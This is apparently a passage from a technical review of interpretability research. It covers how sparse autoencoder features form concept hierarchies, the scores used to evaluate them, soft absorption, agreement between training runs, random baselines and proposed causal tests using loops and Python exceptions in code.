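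A function learned in one programming language can also transfer to others. Christensen and colleagues trained models further on nine Python examples of an invented function, *vantril*, which counts distinct digits. The examples combined three phrasings with three implementations. When asked for the function in nine other languages, the capable models wrote correct versions in several of them. Pythia learned the function in Python but could not write it in any other language, even those it could otherwise use. Counting distinct digits is a familiar operation, so the training may mostly have attached a new name to a function the models could already compute. The transfer would still suggest that the function is shared across languages, because the models saw the new name only with Python programs.

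### A function can have factors too

"Sum of squared digits" combines two choices, squaring the digits and adding them up. If the model represents these separately, an edit estimated from the difference between "sum of squared digits" and "digit sum" should also turn "digit product" into "product of squared digits". This worked in Gemma-4-31B, but only within a limited range of edit strengths.

They then tried four such modifications, including doubling the result and adding 1 to it, on five base functions such as the sum and the maximum of the digits. They derived each edit from base functions, languages and phrasings that differed from the ones they tested it on. The tests also included RWKV-7 13B, which summarises everything so far in a running memory and cannot attend to earlier tokens.

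| Model | Correct programs, out of 160 |
|---|---|
| RWKV-7 13B | 111 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48 |

None of the controls produced the target function. In RWKV-7, 48 of the 49 failures still contained the modification in some form, for instance at the wrong point in the calculation, so the edit had an effect even when the program was wrong. These results suggest that a function can sometimes be divided into smaller parts. But the low rates in the Gemma models and the sensitivity to strength mean that these parts separate less cleanly than function and language do.

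### A grid instead of a tree

"Digit sum in Python" is both a kind of digit sum and a kind of Python program. Four functions and ten languages give 14 general concepts and 40 combinations, and each combination has two parents, a function and a language. As with the Python and Java loops earlier, a tree would have to leave out one of the two parents, and would repeat either "digit sum" under each of the ten languages or "Python" under each of the four functions.

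The combinations fit better in a grid, or in a directed acyclic graph. With strategy as a third factor, "recursive digit sum in Python" has three immediate parents:

- digit sum in Python
- recursive digit sum
- recursive Python program

Each of these in turn has two parents. For example, "recursive digit sum" falls under both "digit sum" and "recursive program". Neither "digit sum" nor "Python" falls under the other, so the hierarchy doesn't rank one above the other.

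Agglomerative clustering produces a hierarchy even when two concepts vary independently. Suppose that, at one layer, changing a program's function moves the activation by 3 and changing its language moves it by 1 in a perpendicular direction. Programs that differ only in language are then 1 apart, those that differ only in function are 3 apart, and those that differ in both are √10 (about 3.2) apart. The algorithm first merges programs with the same function, so the tree has functions at the top and languages below. If the distances were reversed, languages would be at the top. Function explains more of the variation in the middle layers and language explains more elsewhere, so clustering the same model's activations could produce opposite trees at different layers.

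When concepts combine as separate factors, the concepts within each factor can still form a hierarchy. The neurons for Java and C# overlap, which suggests that "C-like language" might be a parent concept of both. Similarly, "aggregate the digits" might be a parent of digit sum and digit product. Christensen and colleagues don't test whether the model represents these parent concepts. An edit from sum to product shows that the model can switch between the two functions, but not that it represents what they have in common.

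Their experiments also edit stored keys and values directly, without an autoencoder, so they don't show which latents a dictionary would contain. As with the "blue square" latents, the sparsity penalty could favour 40 latents for the combinations over 14 for the functions and languages. Those 40 latents would look like specific concepts, but each would be the sum of two general ones if the additive model were exact.

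A combination of concepts can have an effect of its own only where the additive model fails. The correction for strategy and language is the best candidate so far, since "iteration in Haskell" produced programs that "iteration" and "Java" alone did not. A latent that represented this correction would fire on iterative Haskell programs and change how the model implements iteration, beyond the separate effects of "iteration" and "Haskell".

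## How a claimed hierarchy is tested

An edge from "loop" to "for loop" in a graph of latents may reflect a general and a specific concept in the model, but it may also come from an accident of training, from patterns in the text, or from two latents that often fire together for some other reason. Researchers have mostly supported such edges with hand-picked examples or their own measures, which makes methods hard to compare. Grandien and colleagues therefore propose a common list of requirements for concept hierarchies, each with a score that needs no human labels.

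### Seven requirements and their scores

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar a latent's inputs are to each other |
| Abstractness | Share of pairs in which the parent's inputs are more varied than the child's |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the typical inputs of a parent's children are |
| Activation implication | Share of the child's inputs on which the parent also fires |
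| Activation dominance | Where both fire, share of inputs on which the parent is at least as strong |
| Refinement frequency | Share of the parent's inputs on which at least one child fires |
| Conditional correlation | Where any child fires, rank correlation between the strengths of the parent and its strongest child |

The interpretability score comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, who developed it for images. A separate image model turns each input into a vector, and the score is

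s = Σ aᵢ aⱼ sim(i, j) ÷ Σ aᵢ aⱼ

where aᵢ is the latent's strength on input i (scaled to between 0 and 1), sim is the cosine similarity between two inputs' vectors, and the sums run over pairs of inputs. A latent that fires only on koalas scores high, while one that fires on both phones and rulers scores low. The abstractness score checks that the parent has a lower s than the child, as it should if loops vary more than for loops do.

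The last four scores need only the strengths of the latents. Here are some invented strengths on five tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Loop" | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| "For loop" | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

- **Implication is 2/3.** "For loop" fires on tokens 1, 2 and 3, and "loop" fires on two of these.
- **Dominance is 1/2.** Both fire on tokens 1 and 2, and "loop" is at least as strong only on token 1.
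- **Refinement frequency is 1/2.** "Loop" fires on four tokens, and "for loop" fires on two of these.

The conditional correlation uses tokens 1 to 3. From strongest to weakest, their order is 1, 2, 3 for "loop" and 3, 1, 2 for "for loop", which gives a correlation of −0.5.

Token 3 looks like ordinary absorption, since the child fires without its parent. Tokens 4 and 5 may be harmless, because they could be in a while loop and the graph may have no latent for while loops. Grandien and colleagues therefore don't expect a refinement frequency of 1.

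They also expect dominance to hold only on average. An image model may detect an egg in a photo with more confidence than it detects a connection to chickens. Dominance depends on the lengths of the features. If the model's "for" component is twice as long as its "loop" component, the child feature "for" will fire twice as strongly as its parent "loop", even in a dictionary that separates the two perfectly.

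Grandien and colleagues checked the scores for abstractness and sibling similarity on ImageNet, a collection of images with a known hierarchy of classes. They treated each class as a latent that fires on its own images. The more specific class had the higher interpretability score in 94% of parent-child pairs, so the abstractness score works well when the concepts are clear.

The abstractness score is less reliable when parent and child have similar interpretability scores. Pach and colleagues showed people the top images for two latents and asked which set was more focused on one thing. People agreed with the interpretability score 79% of the time overall, but only 56% of the time when the two latents' scores differed by less than 0.1. The abstractness score counts any difference, however small, so for close pairs it is little better than chance.

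### Six designs compared on images

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of autoencoder, each with about 6,100 latents, on representations of captioned photos from three models: CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. H-SAE has a built-in tree, and for the others they built graphs from co-activation. The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP.

| Design | Latents in the graph | Parents | Latents at the third level or deeper |
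|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Group-weighted penalty (Li and Ren) | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the graphs have essentially two levels, parents and children. The exception is a Matryoshka variant that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary. It has to reconstruct each input from its 64 strongest latents, then from its 128 strongest, and so on.

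The implication score can't distinguish between the designs that use co-activation graphs, because these graphs include an edge only if the parent fires on about 90% of the child's inputs. The other scores are more informative. The flat autoencoder did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so even a dictionary with no built-in hierarchy can contain sensible parents and children. But its parents often fired without any child, and the activation strengths of parents and children were inconsistent. The group-weighted penalty did not improve the results.

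In the Matryoshka design with nested dictionaries, which Bussmann and colleagues tested on language, parents were more specific than their children about as often as they were less specific. The nested-sparsity version did better, and its children often fired with their parents. However, some of its extra depth may come from near-copies. About 1,700 of its latents had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling, mostly at the lower levels. A test that treats similarity between siblings as evidence of a hierarchy can't detect this problem, because copies are as similar as siblings can be.

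H-SAE shows most clearly that a built-in tree is not necessarily meaningful. Its child features fire only when their parents do, but its abstractness score was close to zero, compared with 0.5 for random pairs. In nearly every pair, the parent was more specific than the child. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no clear connection to either. Grandien and colleagues attribute the low score to the children, many of which had no recognisable concept.

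The original H-SAE paper found more sensible trees, but it used text instead of images and gave each small dictionary four or eight dimensions instead of 16. Either difference might have affected the trees.

The comparison used three models that process photographs. The main trends were similar for all three, which suggests that the results depend more on how the autoencoder learns than on which image model supplies the data. The ranking would still need to be tested on code. The similarity-based scores would also need a model that turns code snippets into vectors. If that model placed snippets close together because they share variable names, a latent for the name `node` could look more interpretable than a latent for loops.

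### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues also found what they call soft absorption, in which the parent still fires but gets weaker as the child gets stronger.

The loop example shows how this can arise. Let ℓ and f again be the perpendicular "loop" and "for" directions, and suppose that the activation on a token is ℓ + s f, where s varies between tokens. The dictionary has a parent "loop" latent with direction ℓ and a child "for loop" latent with direction 0.6ℓ + 0.8f. Whenever the child fires, it contributes part of the ℓ component, which leaves less for the parent to contribute.

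| s | "For loop" strength | "Loop" strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, and the model's "loop" content is always 1. Implication is also perfect because "loop" fires every time, but dominance is only 1/3 and the conditional correlation is −1. If s rises slightly, to 1.33, the parent stops firing and absorption is complete.

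A penalty on latent strengths would encourage this, because the strengths in the first row add up to 1.2, compared with 1.4 for separate "loop" and "for" latents. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation. The flat autoencoder in the comparison keeps the 64 strongest latents instead of using a penalty, and it still showed soft absorption.

The average conditional correlation was above zero for every design with a graph, but many parent-child groups had negative correlations. The Matryoshka designs reduced complete absorption more than soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent parents may be more useful than a sparser one without them.

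Soft absorption can mislead anyone who uses a latent's activation to measure how strongly a model represents a concept. If the "loop" latent activates at 0.1 on one token and 0.7 on another, the second token may seem more loop-like, even though the model represents "loop" equally strongly on both.

### Comparison with a known taxonomy

The seven scores measure whether a hierarchy is consistent, but not whether it matches one that people already use. Pach and colleagues tested for such a match using iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things with a full biological taxonomy. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with nested groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, choosing these sizes to correspond to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families.

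They placed each latent in the taxonomy as follows:

1. Take the 16 images on which the latent fires most strongly.
2. For each pair of images, find the lowest common ancestor, which is the smallest group that contains both species.
3. Average the depths of these ancestors, where a kingdom has depth 1 and a family has depth 5.

An average of 2 would suggest a latent that covers several classes within one phylum.

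| Group of latents | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth | 3.33 | 2.92 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 4.06 |

Later groups tend to be more specific, and Pach and colleagues conclude that the Matryoshka order can align with a human taxonomy, but the alignment is loose. If the first three latents represented the three kingdoms, their average depth would be near 1, but it is 3.33. The second group is more general than the first, and the most general and most specific groups differ by little more than one level of the taxonomy.

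Using each latent's strongest inputs may explain part of this. If a plant latent fires most strongly on orchids, its top 16 images will make it look like an orchid latent. Sampling images from the whole range of activation strengths would reduce this problem. The method also places each latent separately and doesn't check the links between them, so a "beetle" latent under a "fern" latent would fit the expected depths perfectly.

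Python's built-in exceptions could serve as a similar taxonomy for code. What follows is an illustration, not a reported study. Each exception class inherits from a more general one, and part of the tree looks like this:

```
Exception
├── ArithmeticError
│   ├── OverflowError
│   └── ZeroDivisionError
├── LookupError
│   ├── IndexError
│   └── KeyError
└── OSError
    ├── FileNotFoundError
    └── TimeoutError
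```

These are all "is a kind of" relations rather than part-whole relations. They also affect how programs behave, since `except LookupError` catches both `IndexError` and `KeyError`.

In the tree of exception classes, `Exception` has depth 1, the classes directly below it have depth 2, and the most specific classes have depth 3. Each pair of a latent's strongest inputs is scored by the depth of the most specific class that covers both, and the scores are averaged. If the four strongest inputs are two cases of `KeyError` and two of `IndexError`, two of the six pairs score 3 because their inputs are of the same class, and the other four score 2 because they meet at `LookupError`. The average is 2.33. If the four inputs are instead `KeyError`, `IndexError`, `ZeroDivisionError` and `FileNotFoundError`, the average is 1.17, so the latent belongs near the top of the tree.

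The links between latents could also be tested against Python's class hierarchy. If one latent best matches `LookupError` and its supposed child best matches `KeyError`, the link agrees with the hierarchy, because `KeyError` inherits from `LookupError`. Repeating the test with the specific classes shuffled among the general ones would show how many links to expect to agree by chance.

Spelling is less of a problem with exceptions than with many other categories. Nothing in the name `TimeoutError` suggests that it is a kind of `OSError`. To rule out the influence of names altogether, a test could use code that raises an exception without naming it. For example, `{}["a"]` raises a `KeyError` and `[][0]` raises an `IndexError`.

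A match with Python's exception hierarchy would be good evidence that the feature dictionary reflects it, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the model might group exceptions in a different but reasonable way. For example, it might group `KeyError` with `FileNotFoundError`, since both occur when a program tries to access something that isn't there.

### Agreement between training runs

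Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights can learn quite different dictionaries, so an edge that appears in only one of several runs is weak evidence about the model.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how closely runs agree. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one, making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They then computed the average cosine between paired directions and the average correlation between paired strengths. They tested seven methods on two image models and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, with three runs per setting.

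Their own method was the most consistent, averaging 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for strengths. The improvements they report imply averages of about 0.71 and 0.57 for the six autoencoder designs they compared it with. Their method is slower because it solves an optimisation problem for each input instead of using an encoder to compute all strengths in one step, and they haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

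Reproducing a hierarchy in another run requires matching edges as well as matching latents, and an edge can reappear only if both of its latents do. If 70% of latents have a clear counterpart in the other run, and the matches are independent, at most about 49% of edges can reappear. Few studies report how many do. Two graphs of the same size can have entirely different edges, so the stable graph size that Grandien and colleagues found does not show that the hierarchy itself was reproduced.

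Runs can also produce similar summary figures when all of them are wrong. In Plascencia's artificial test, no autoencoder recovered all the features, yet the 20 runs in each setting ended with nearly the same loss.

Choi and colleagues compared groups of latents rather than single latents. They clustered the directions in dictionaries trained on CLIP, then checked whether a second run put similar numbers of latents into the same clusters. The rank correlation between cluster sizes was 0.95 for their method and 0.22 for a Matryoshka autoencoder. The Matryoshka design protects general latents, but it doesn't necessarily produce the same broad structure each time. However, these clusters only group similar directions and don't link parents to children.

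Across the methods and settings that Choi and colleagues tried on artificial data, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions and 0.99 with recovery of the true strengths. They caution that agreement alone does not establish recovery. A hierarchy could be stable across runs and still be wrong for at least two reasons.

Absorption could leave the "loop" latent missing from every training run. If merging "loop" with "for" lowers the training loss, training favours that merge each time.

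A method can also have a high direction score while producing many duplicate latents. Without its safeguard against duplicates, Choi and colleagues' method had a higher direction score on CLIP than the full version (0.85 compared with 0.78), but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates, compared with one in the full version.

A method can give stable results and still split a general concept into narrower ones. With Choi and colleagues' method, one latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails and puppies. Two ordinary designs kept almost the same broad latent at both sizes. The six latents also mix parts of a dog with a kind of dog, so even a reproducible split need not divide a concept into its kinds.

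### Baselines with random weights

The shuffled model of Bricken and colleagues showed that some latents come from the text rather than from what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They then had another language model describe the latents, and scored how well the descriptions predicted where the latents fire.

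Trained and random models scored similarly in many settings, especially when the models were larger. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance. Random models therefore seem to preserve enough of the text's structure to produce latents that a language model can describe.

The latents of trained and random models did differ in how closely they were tied to single tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activation over different tokens, which is zero for a latent that fires only on `for` and higher for one that fires on many tokens. Average entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not show the same rise.

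This is some evidence that training produces more general latents in later layers. But high entropy doesn't always mean an abstract concept, because latents in the control with random token vectors also had high entropy but no clear meaning.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, found clearer differences using labelled concepts. Autoencoders trained on Pythia-1B did much better in most of these tests than those trained on a random version of it. But the random model scored higher on a test of whether removing a few latents affects the probe for one concept without affecting others. The researchers couldn't compare absorption because the spelling test requires a model that can name first letters.

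For a claimed hierarchy in code, the corresponding baseline would be a graph built from the same programs using a model with random weights. If that graph also had an edge from "Python" to "Python `for`", the edge would not require a learned concept of either, since the tokens and their neighbours would be enough to produce it. An edge found only in the trained model must depend on training in some way, but it could still reflect a learned tendency to predict certain words together rather than a category.

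Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed the latents' directions at random values in one baseline and the encoder's weights at random values in another. In a third, they let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

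| | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures cannot show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The warning is fair, but their baselines are not entirely random, because each one still learns some of its weights. In the third baseline, a direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to the starting point.

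Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four dictionary designs they tested, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. A child feature is never more common than its parent and is usually rarer, so a dictionary with this bias would tend to find "loop" and miss "loop over the lines of a file". But the artificial features had no parents or children, so the experiment doesn't show how absorption would change the result.

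### Changing a parent to see what happens to its children

The checks described so far don't show whether the model uses the hierarchy. If the "loop" feature is a real parent of the "for loop" and "while loop" features, changing it should affect behaviour that both kinds of loop share.

Changing a single latent can change what a model writes about. Pach and colleagues connected an autoencoder to the part of a model that processes images, then changed one latent at a time. When they increased a "pencil" latent, the model's love poem became a poem about pencils. When they reduced a "laptop" latent, the model first described the laptop in a photo as a computer monitor, and stopped mentioning it only after a larger reduction. Reducing "laptop" may have left a more general concept such as "computer" in place. This is only one example, though, and the researchers did not test parent and child latents.

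No one appears to have published a systematic test of this kind for parent and child latents, on code or text. The closest result in code is the quotation-mark circuit in the sparse models of Gao and colleagues. That circuit depends on a signal shared by single and double quotes.

For loops, such a test could use `break`, which is valid in both kinds, and the line `i += 1`, which many while loops need and for loops usually don't. A real hierarchy makes several predictions:

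- Removing "loop" should make `break` less likely in for loops and while loops alike.
- Removing "while loop" should make `i += 1` less likely in while loops, but should have little effect on `break` in for loops.
- Removing "loop" from code without a loop should change very little.

Experimenters have to measure the effect in a later layer or in the model's output. If they remove ℓ from the activation ℓ + f and run the same autoencoder again, a merged "for loop" latent drops from 1.41 to 0.71. The model computes nothing between these two measurements, so the drop follows from the overlap between the parent and child directions, even though it looks like an effect of the parent on the child.

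The test also needs random latents as controls, as in Vasson and colleagues' study of variable roles, to show how much of the change in `break` is general damage. An unrelated latent that fires on the same tokens, such as one for indentation, would be a stricter control. A successful edit doesn't prove that the latent's direction is one of the model's own features, because the random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues matched trained autoencoders on targeted edits.

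A failed edit is not conclusive either, because the model may store the same information in other latents or in the part of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. With soft absorption, the "for loop" latent supplies most of the "loop" content on some tokens, so removing the "loop" latent would leave that content in place. Removing the whole direction ℓ from the activation would avoid this problem.

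Even if removing ℓ succeeds, the model could still have two similar features for the two kinds of loop and no general "loop" feature, because removing what they share would weaken both. Adding ℓ outside any loop is therefore a stronger test, if it makes `break` more likely without making the model treat the code as specifically a for loop or a while loop.
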